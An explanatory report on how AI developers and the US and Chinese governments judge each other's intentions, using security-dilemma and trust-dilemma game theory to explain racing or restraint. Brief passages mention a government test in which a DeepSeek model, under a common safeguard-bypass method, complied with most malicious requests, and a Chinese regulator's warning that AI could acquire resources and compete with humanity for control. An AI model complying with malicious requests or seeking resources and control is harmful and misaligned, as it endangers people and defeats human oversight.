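# What AI developers and governments believe about their rivals' intentions, and how those beliefs drive racing or restraint

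## Why does it matter what AI developers think their rivals intend?

Frontier developers are the companies and state programmes that build the most capable general AI models. Some aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Many of their leaders say publicly that such systems could do enormous harm if people lost control of them. When asked why they do not slow down, they and their supporters usually answer that a competitor would carry on, build such a system first and use it badly. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, notes that this competitor can be Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or, especially, China.

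The argument depends on beliefs about other people. Those beliefs can support racing, which means developing AI faster or with less care than one would without a rival. They can also support restraint, which means going more slowly or choosing not to use an AI advantage against a rival.

Two contests are taking place at the same time. In the one between the United States and China, governments decide which chips may cross borders, what the armed forces buy and which safety rules apply, while companies build most of the AI. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a US federal government that has moved away from a market-driven approach. Under its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asserts influence over the whole chain of AI technology, and the main reason it gives is beating China. California and New York have meanwhile passed AI laws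 closer to the Biden administration's approach, and it remains unsettled whether the federal government or the states will prevail. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba train the models, and the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool their computing power.

The other contest is between companies. A few chief executives decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. The two contests involve some of the same people as well as the same subject. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that several of President Trump's senior technology appointees came from the investment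 firms and AI companies that lobby them. An executive who rushes to release a model may be thinking of China, a domestic competitor, or both.

### Three beliefs in one sentence

"We must beat China" usually combines three beliefs about China, namely how capable it is, what it is trying to build, and what it would do if it won. The last is about China's intentions. Any of the three can be true while the others are false, and each requires different evidence.

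The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 shows how easily beliefs about a rival's capabilities merge with beliefs about its intentions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the AI race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. R1 was good evidence of Chinese capability, but weak evidence that the company or the Chinese state was seeking superintelligence, and almost no evidence of what either would do with it. By contrast, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, his claim depended heavily on what the Chinese Communist Party would do with a lead.

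Developers and governments can estimate a rival's capability from its published models and test scores, although *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Plans and budgets give evidence of the rival's aims. Its intentions are harder to judge because they concern a choice it has not yet faced and may not have thought through. Even a sincere promise may not last, since leaders change their minds and cannot bind their successors.

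### The security dilemma

That last difficulty is an old one in the study of war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have that option. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any rival's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, British ministers saw an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis agrees that the fleet was an anti-British instrument, but thinks the ministers overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to British ships.

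Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* calls on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and presents this as a way to protect democracy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe that such plans give the Chinese and Russian governments a clear reason to fear for their own security.

An official who sees a rival building quickly therefore has two possible explanations. The rival may be hostile and willing to exploit an advantage even if it felt safe, or it may be arming only because it feels threatened. The distinction matters because reassurance may calm a fearful rival but will only help a hostile one. The two are hard to tell apart, because both build and both describe what they build as defensive.

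A rival's fast building can be weak evidence of hostility. If the official initially thinks hostility and fear are equally likely, and estimates a 95 per cent chance that a hostile rival would build fast and an 80 per cent chance that a fearful one would, then seeing the rival build fast should raise the official's probability of hostility from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent (0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and 0.80).

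People often conclude far more than that. Jervis traces the mistake to a failure of empathy. Leaders who know their own arms are defensive, he argues, assume that the rival knows it too, so they take any objection as proof of aggression. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that a nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the proverb "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally agreed and compared the treaty to a law against burglary.

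The opposite mistake, treating an aggressive rival as a fearful one, can be worse. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the previous war. Their policy might have suited a fearful Germany, but it helped lead to a war that devastated Europe. Neither assumption is therefore a safe default, and long experience with a rival does not necessarily produce agreement about its motives. Three decades into the Cold War, 36 per cent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive.

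### When belief decides

What AI developers think their rivals intend may not matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets out the common argument that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. On this argument, the United States falls behind if it stops while China continues, and wins if it continues while China stops. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used similar reasoning to oppose an October 2025 call to ban superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. The institute cited Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

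In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each does better by racing whether or not the other races. Each can therefore decide to race without forming any view of its rival.

The one difference in a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, is that each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. The older name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they all wait for the stag, though each will chase a rabbit if he thinks the others are about to. Each side will race if it expects the other to race and hold back otherwise, so their beliefs about each other determine the outcome.

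The table gives illustrative values to one player. The two games differ only in the value of racing alone.

| Own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (both games) | 4 | 0 |
| Race, trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |
| Race, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the trust dilemma, a player's best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival races. Holding back is worth 4 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, so its expected value is 4 − 4*p*. Racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, so its expected value is 3 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third. Above one third, racing is the better choice, even though the player would still most prefer that nobody races. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected value of racing is 5 − 3*p*, which is higher than the 4 − 4*p* from holding back for every value of *p*.

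To put it generally, let *R* be the value of mutual restraint, *T* of racing alone, *P* of mutual racing and *S* of holding back while the rival races. In a trust dilemma *R* is greater than *T*, and *P* is greater than *S*. Racing becomes the better choice when

*p* > (*R* − *T*) / [(*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)]

Here *R* − *T* is what a developer gains from restraint if its rival also holds back, and *P* − *S* is what it loses from restraint if the rival races. If *T* exceeds *R*, the developer gains nothing from restraint in either case, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

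The formula also shows why the beliefs should be kept separate. Beliefs about what the rival is trying to build affect *p*, while beliefs about what it would do after winning affect *S*. Imagine two officials who read the same intelligence report and both put the chance that the rival races at 40 per cent, but disagree about its intentions. One thinks the rival is hostile and values its victory at 0, so the threshold is one third and the official votes to race. The other thinks the rival is merely fearful and values its victory at 1, which raises the threshold to one half, so this official votes to hold back.

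A rival's capability also affects *S*, since a weak rival that cheats may not gain much. Jervis regards the fear of exploitation as the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and notes that states able to withstand being cheated need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. The Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country was in that position. The programme's advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Some people expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. They give *S* a very low value, so even a small chance that a rival is racing alarms them.

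The amount of trust that restraint requires therefore depends on the payoffs assumed. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence risks war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy, so they rate mutual restraint very highly. In their illustrative table, it is worth 10 to each side, against 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back while the rival races. With those values, a state should hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above eight ninths. They infer that verification (checking that the other side is keeping a commitment) could be far from perfect and still suffice. This seems right if leaders share their view of the dangers. But a leader who thinks superintelligence is easy to control may well prefer winning to mutual restraint. That leader faces a prisoner's dilemma, and would race even if sure that the rival was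 holding back. Published models of AI races draw the boundary between racing and restraint in different places. Roussel and colleagues point out that players act on the dangers they perceive, not the real ones, and this applies to all the models.

### Is it an arms race?

Scholars mostly avoid calling the competition an arms race, though politicians and journalists often do. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars are generally reluctant to apply the term to AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They accept that the competition may contain an arms race in military AI. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) argues against the label because only a minority of the capabilities that countries pursue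 are wholly military, and because weapons, once made, do not raise productivity as AI may.

A separate objection is that the two countries may not be racing to superintelligence at all. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls today that marked the nuclear competition. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. A government convinced it was in a race for dominance would be unlikely to do that, unless it thought selling chips was the way to win.

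Competition over AI can be dangerous even if it is not an arms race. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that it can still work as a security dilemma, because each side is unsure how the other will use what it builds. But the term "arms race" still has some practical effect. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the building of nuclear weapons as a classic prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who accepts "arms race" as a description of AI can easily assume that AI has the same structure, without asking whether the payoffs fit.

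### How anyone can tell what a leader believes

If beliefs about rivals can change a decision, it matters whether outsiders can find out what those beliefs are. Outsiders have four main kinds of evidence: public statements, private documents, written policies and spending.

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence of what developers believe about their rivals, but the least reliable, because professing fear of China can help a developer raise money. The New Yorker has reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government funding to keep pace. According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), the intelligence agencies found no evidence of any such project, and one official called the claim a sales pitch. This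 is strong evidence that the claim was unfounded, but weaker evidence that Altman knew it was.

Fear of China can also help technology companies win lighter regulation. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restrictions would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its submission on the AI Action Plan and used it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the industry, says in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that the arms-race framing is a critical asset that wins American firms their government's support.

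People who profit from a belief may still hold it sincerely. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing the 2024 warning about China, and the fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund could be a motive for the warning or a sign that Aschenbrenner meant it. The NonZero Newsletter describes Amodei's hawkishness on China as more ideological and Altman's as more opportunistic, although both men stress the importance of winning and both companies use that point in lobbying. The distinction may be fair, but it is a judgment of character that the two men's words alone would not support.

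Private documents help show what developers believe because the people writing them usually have less reason to protect a public image. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* describes one case, again from the New Yorker's investigation. OpenAI had played down an early idea for setting world leaders against one another, describing it as an exploration of ways to encourage cooperation between nations. Documents from the time reportedly showed that the plan was real and popular with executives, who abandoned it only after employees talked of quitting. Such records can still mislead, because leakers choose what to leak and people write memos to win internal arguments as well as to record what they think.

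An internal paper's omissions can be revealing. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured going ahead after considering Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but not the possibility that neither would build.

Written policies commit a government more than speeches do, but officials write them for several audiences. America's AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to explore paths towards general AI. Transformer takes these texts as a sign that Beijing has other priorities. That is the natural reading, though a government that wanted to hide an AGI project would also leave it out of its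 published plans. Translation can mislead too, since the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests wide usefulness more than an endpoint to be reached.

Spending is harder to fake than a speech, but it depends on what a developer can afford as well as what it wants. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, while Zhipu AI, whose chief executive has spoken of pursuing AGI, has raised about $2 billion. Chinese developers have less capital and fewer advanced chips, so their modest budgets are equally consistent with having no interest in a race and with wanting to race but lacking the means. American spending is no easier to interpret, because a company might build a data centre out of fear of China, fear of another American company, or to serve customers who are already waiting.

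## What do American developers and officials think China intends?

American developers and officials broadly agree that China wants to lead the world in AI, but they disagree about what it would do with a lead. Some of those most determined to beat China say very little about what it would do.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gives the fullest account from a developer. It describes two ways the competition could look in 2028. In one, the United States and its allies are far ahead. In the other, Chinese companies are nearly level, and the Chinese Communist Party can automate repression at home and shape the rules for AI abroad.

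### Repression, military power and copying

Anthropic's main fear is repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and coerce the rest, and AI could do that work instead. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and to exports of Chinese surveillance technology that help other autocrats stifle dissent. These examples are its best evidence because they show what the Party already does with weaker tools. The concern also holds whether China is a hostile rival or a fearful one, since a government that fears foreigners can still oppress its own citizens.

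The military evidence reveals less about China's intentions. Anthropic notes that People's Liberation Army strategists see AI as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass American forces, and that the army is buying commercial models, including some from DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. China would probably do the same if it wanted only to defend itself. Anthropic adds that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them without human help, the Party could have used it against American infrastructure. That is a claim about opportunity rather than intent, although China's record of hacking American companies and agencies makes it easy to believe the Party would have done so.

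Anthropic also cites distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. It says Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and calls the practice industrial espionage. In September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) since at least late 2024. According to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, the agencies said the Chinese government was potentially aware of this, which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. Distillation shows that Chinese companies want to catch up and will break rules to do so, but it doesn't show what their government would do with a lead, since any company short of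 chips has a reason to copy.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, makes the boldest claim about China's intentions in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee. He says the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" of the most important technologies and supply chains, not coexistence with the United States. As evidence, he cites "dual circulation", a Chinese economic strategy that he describes as making China independent of foreign supplies while making other countries dependent on Chinese goods. He also cites Xi Jinping, who told the Politburo in April 2025 that China lacked some basic theory and key technologies, and must face up to the gap and seize the initiative in AI.

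Xi's remarks show that he is ambitious and knows China is behind, but not what he would do once ahead. A leader who felt threatened by American AI could have made the same remarks. Washington uses similarly strong language about global dominance in its AI Action Plan.

### A lead of one to two years

Anthropic concludes that the United States should keep China from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them. It thinks China has the talent, energy and data to compete, but not the computing power. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese developers have stayed close to their American rivals partly by smuggling chips and partly by renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which export controls do not cover.

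In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more. It believes that closing these loopholes and stopping distillation might extend the lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Anthropic argues that export controls work, citing Chinese executives who complain of a chip shortage. It discounts Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile, because it suspects them of trying to influence American policy. That suspicion is reasonable, but executives who hope to buy American chips also have a motive for what they say.

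Safety is part of the case for a large lead. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models with less testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It also doubts that Chinese developers are careful enough already. By 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In an American government test that used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures suggest carelessness, which may call for a different response than malice would.

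Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they go best when the United States is well ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China on AI, holds a similar view. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported in May 2026 that Bessent doubted there would be talks if China were leading.

Later events support only part of this. By November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and were preparing a dialogue on superintelligence. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) notes that American models were only months ahead that autumn. Such modest talks evidently do not require a lead of a year or two, though stricter agreements might.

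### The entente strategy

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already proposed much of this. *Machines of Loving Grace* called it the entente strategy and credited the idea to a draft from the think tank RAND. As Transformer summarizes it, a group of allied countries would build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a choice between becoming liberal democracies, with a share in AI's economic benefits, and facing a superior army equipped with AI.

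Amodei gives a later and gentler version in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of a democratic coalition would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which is what Anthropic most fears from the Party, so the Party could join only if it gave that up.

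Amodei's argument depends as much on his beliefs about power as on his beliefs about China. The essay compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. On that view, a rival's lead is frightening almost regardless of the rival's character. The lead Anthropic wants for 2028 is one to two years. Amodei also warns that democratic governments and AI companies could abuse the technology, and he proposes legal checks on both, which suggests he fears unchecked power as much as Chinese ambition.

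### A rival determined to overtake

OpenAI emphasizes China's ambition more than its system of government. In a March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches the goal China's State Council set in 2017, so the claim is well founded as a statement of China's aim.

OpenAI had less evidence of what China would do after taking the lead. It predicted that Beijing would coerce countries into adopting Chinese systems if they needed AI tools and money for infrastructure. It also said the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek, which it called state-controlled, to alter its models to cause harm. OpenAI added that DeepSeek's models more readily explained identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and it treated this as a further sign of the Party's attitudes. That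 inference is weak because the models may simply have had little safety training.

Most of the policies OpenAI then proposed would help the company itself. It asked for looser copyright rules, relief from state AI laws, and government support for data centres and energy. It also proposed bans on Chinese AI infrastructure across allied countries. In a second submission that October, OpenAI (2025) tied the American lead to chips, data, talent and energy.

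Altman has since changed his tone. Fortune reported in September 2026 that he thought President Trump and Xi would both win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI development. Someone would want such a deal only if they believed that China might keep it or that the United States could catch it cheating.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, instead forecast what Beijing would want once it understood the technology. It predicted that the Party would "wake up" to AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat it. The forecast is hard to refute, because it could be right whether or not China has an AGI project now. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the essay brought into the mainstream an idea that Silicon Valley had discussed for years, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The US-China Economic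 and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended such a project for AGI.

### Fear of losing

Senior members of the Trump administration describe losing the AI race in starker terms than the companies do. At an event held by the news site Breitbart in September 2026, Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that America's defence budget would not protect it. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports his further claim that America cannot pause because China will not. In the terms of the trust dilemma, Bessent was assuming that China would almost certainly race and that holding back while it did would be ruinous, and anyone who believes both will race.

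Treasury Secretary Bessent also described the rival as hostile, telling a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

Trump argues for racing without portraying China as hostile. He rejected calls for a slowdown that month, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*, he also said that Xi "wants to get along" and that China had been very fair with the United States in recent years. Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax, so he presumably sees little to gain from mutual restraint. A president with those beliefs would race whatever he thought of Xi, even with proof that China's intentions were good.

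Some of the rhetoric may depend on the audience. The Straits Times thought that Bessent's September remarks were aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. In November, shortly before travelling to China, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations only that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. The two speeches are compatible, but they give very different impressions of what Bessent believes.

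### Americans who dissent

Some officials want to beat China but reject the idea of a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. The administration later decided to open talks with China on superintelligence, which fits poorly with that view.

If AGI is far off, there is less reason to keep chips from China, and victory can be defined differently. Sacks, who has since left his White House post, defines it as the world running on American technology. He would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own.

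Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, agrees. It has called export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Chhabra replies that America should export its own models, chips and data centres together but should not supply parts for China's. Otherwise, he argues, Chinese companies will use American parts until they can compete without them, as he says happened with 5G telephone networks. Amodei thinks the whole approach treats AI as an instrument of trade policy, as the internet was treated. He thinks AI will instead reset the balance of power between nations. This dispute is largely about what AI will become, so two people could agree about China's intentions and still take opposite sides.

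Some researchers think the usual story about China is wrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", arguing that it misdescribes China's priorities and could bring about the contest it describes. A review by He and Heeks of academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war" cites critics who say that the story exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and encourages militarization.

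Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim concerns only a race to a particular goal, so it is compatible with everything Anthropic says about Xinjiang. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. But it also says that 2026 may offer a once-in-a-generation chance to secure a lead, and that a lead in computing power compounds into a lasting lead in AI. Such a contest could be almost as hard to re-enter as a race with a finish line.

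### Who gains from the belief

A good deal of evidence supports the critics' suspicion of motive. In the best-known case, Altman reportedly warned intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Defence contractors have made similar appeals. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

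Others have used the belief to oppose regulation. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, a California bill on safety tests. In a submission the following March, OpenAI cited the bill as an example of the rules that federal law should shield companies from. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related state bills that year and listed the resulting patchwork among China's strategic advantages. The AI Now Institute finds the same argument in fights over competition law and data privacy, and in appeals for public money.

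Technology companies and investors are spending heavily on this message. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a campaign group called Leading the Future in August 2025. By the following spring it had raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China achieve AI superiority. Meta has set up two campaign groups and funds the American Edge Project, which advertises on the same theme. *Why Do We Need AGI?* (Costigan) describes one of the project's advertisements, in which the screen turns red over the photograph of a man facing tanks in Beijing in 1989 and a voice says that China has a darker vision of AI. Another group with backers in the technology industry paid influencers to present China as a technological threat, according to a WIRED report cited in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026).

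None of this settles whether the belief is true. If a lobbyist would say that China seeks dominance whether or not it did, the statement is not evidence for or against the belief, and listeners should look at evidence about China instead. There is also some evidence that Anthropic sincerely holds the belief. It has a commercial interest in hampering Chinese developers, whose models are much cheaper than its own. But in September 2025 it also stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which meant turning away paying customers. A company that merely found the fear of China useful would have had less reason to do that, though the decision may also have pleased Washington.

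People who want to race question their opponents' motives too. When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Sacks said it smacked of "regulatory capture", an attempt to protect established companies with rules that hold back newer ones. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump was just as suspicious of industry leaders who asked for regulation. Almost every position on China benefits some company, so dismissing beliefs because they are convenient would mean dismissing nearly all of them.

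### From a commission to the White House

The belief reached policy largely through a few institutions and the people who moved between them. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

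In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer, drawing on a report in WIRED, credits the main work to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the commission. Two others, Ben Buchanan and Chhabra, became White House advisers on technology.

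Transformer reports that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI only after ChatGPT came out, a month after the controls, and that the idea then spread that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. People like Matheny, though, had been thinking about extreme risks for years. By January 2025, Biden's senior officials were telling Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning.

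Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded both the research centre and RAND, as well as fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism. Chhabra, who has moved to Anthropic, told the Senate that the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough. These connections show how the belief spread, but they are weaker evidence that anyone was persuaded, since an administration already worried about China would have hired people who shared that worry.

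The change of president altered American policy more than it altered beliefs about China. The White House received more than 10,000 public comments on its AI Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and concern about China's progress appeared in nearly every submission that Just Security discussed. The White House science office, headed by a former managing director of Scale AI, then led the drafting. Biden's officials had concluded that China must not have America's best chips, while Sacks and Nvidia concluded that America would win by selling chips abroad. In December 2025, Chhabra urged the Trump administration not to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, but it has since allowed some sales.

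## What do Chinese developers and officials think the United States intends?

Chinese officials usually say the United States wants to hold China back, which they call containment, and they point to American limits on chip sales. Security officials and military writers also fear attacks, from online rumours to a surprise strike. Engineers at Chinese companies sound less worried, at least when they talk to foreign reporters, and focus more on catching up.

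### Xi's complaint

Xi Jinping set out the official position on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was his first time attending the event, which China has hosted since 2018 (Khaliq, 2026, *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*). In the speech, published by the state news agency Xinhua as *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he said that countries should keep AI under human control at all times and asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others".

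Xi did not name the United States in that passage, but a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026) calls it a veiled jab at American export controls, which is the obvious reading. His complaint nearly describes a security dilemma, except that he presents the harm to others as a country's choice, whereas in a security dilemma it can be an unwanted side effect.

The call for human control contains no accusation, and other Chinese officials share the concern behind it. In 2025, China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, acquire resources on its own and compete with humanity for control. American safety researchers have similar concerns. So when Chinese officials dismiss American warnings about AI, as they did in September 2026, they are probably questioning the motives behind the warnings more than the danger itself.

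The speech also had a diplomatic purpose. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and announced a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai. A leader seeking those countries' support would want to portray China as generous and the United States as selfish, whatever he privately believed.

### The minister of state security

Chen Yixin, who heads China's main civilian intelligence agency, wrote for a more domestic audience. His article appeared on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by the cyberspace regulator. The article opens by calling AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and a new arena for rivalry among major powers (translated by Cowhig, 2026).

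Mint reported this as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. The Chinese text, reproduced in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), does not name any country at that point, though Chen almost certainly means the United States. He was also repeating Xi, whom Williams (2025) quotes describing the contest over innovation as the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". The phrase is therefore better evidence of the Party's doctrine than of Chen's own views.

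Five of the six risks listed next involve hostile forces or foreign powers. The other concerns opaque algorithms, misuse of personal data and laws that lag behind the technology.

Chen puts political security first. He fears that hostile forces will threaten China's political system by using deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict. Some Americans have given him grounds to worry about the system's survival. Amodei's entente strategy, for instance, would press authoritarian governments to become liberal democracies.

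In the excerpts in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new stage in cyber conflict. He says that some countries and organisations can now find software flaws in bulk and link them into attacks, and that this endangers China's critical infrastructure. He also accuses foreign intelligence agencies of using AI to gather state data and trade secrets, and blames careless Chinese users for putting sensitive information into foreign AI products.

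To illustrate the military risk, Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he says AI played a key role by helping to gather intelligence and identify targets. This is evidence of how American forces will use AI in wartime, but it is only weak evidence of whether they would start a war with China.

Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks State Security Minister Chen Yixin's article shows that Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared mission. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* reports that Gao read it as a warning before talks with Washington that China would not trade away data sovereignty or political security for a safety agreement. Most of the article fits that reading, but Chen also called for deeper international cooperation, according to Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. Beijing's deep suspicion evidently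 did not rule out a limited deal, since within about two months the two governments had agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

Like American defence contractors, Chen has an interest in finding threats, because a security ministry gains authority when the country feels exposed to spies and saboteurs. His article is good evidence of what the ministry wants other officials to prepare for, but weaker evidence of how likely the ministry thinks an American attack is.

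### The charge of containment

Chen's remaining risk is the one Chinese writers raise most readily against Washington. He says that "relevant countries" use blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed software to restrict others in the name of national security. In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, an op-ed on AI governance, Zhang Xin likewise accuses certain Western countries of a technology blockade and of trying to use AI to contain others. Zhang cites the American slogan "small yard, high fence" as evidence of these restrictions, though American officials used it to stress that their strict controls covered only a narrow range of technologies.

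The controls are the best evidence for the charge. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American policy, describes how they expanded. In October 2022, Washington restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It later changed the performance limits and blacklisted Chinese companies across the semiconductor supply chain. The rules also applied outside the United States, and drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will.

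In April 2025, Washington banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington would tighten the rules again whenever China adapted to them.

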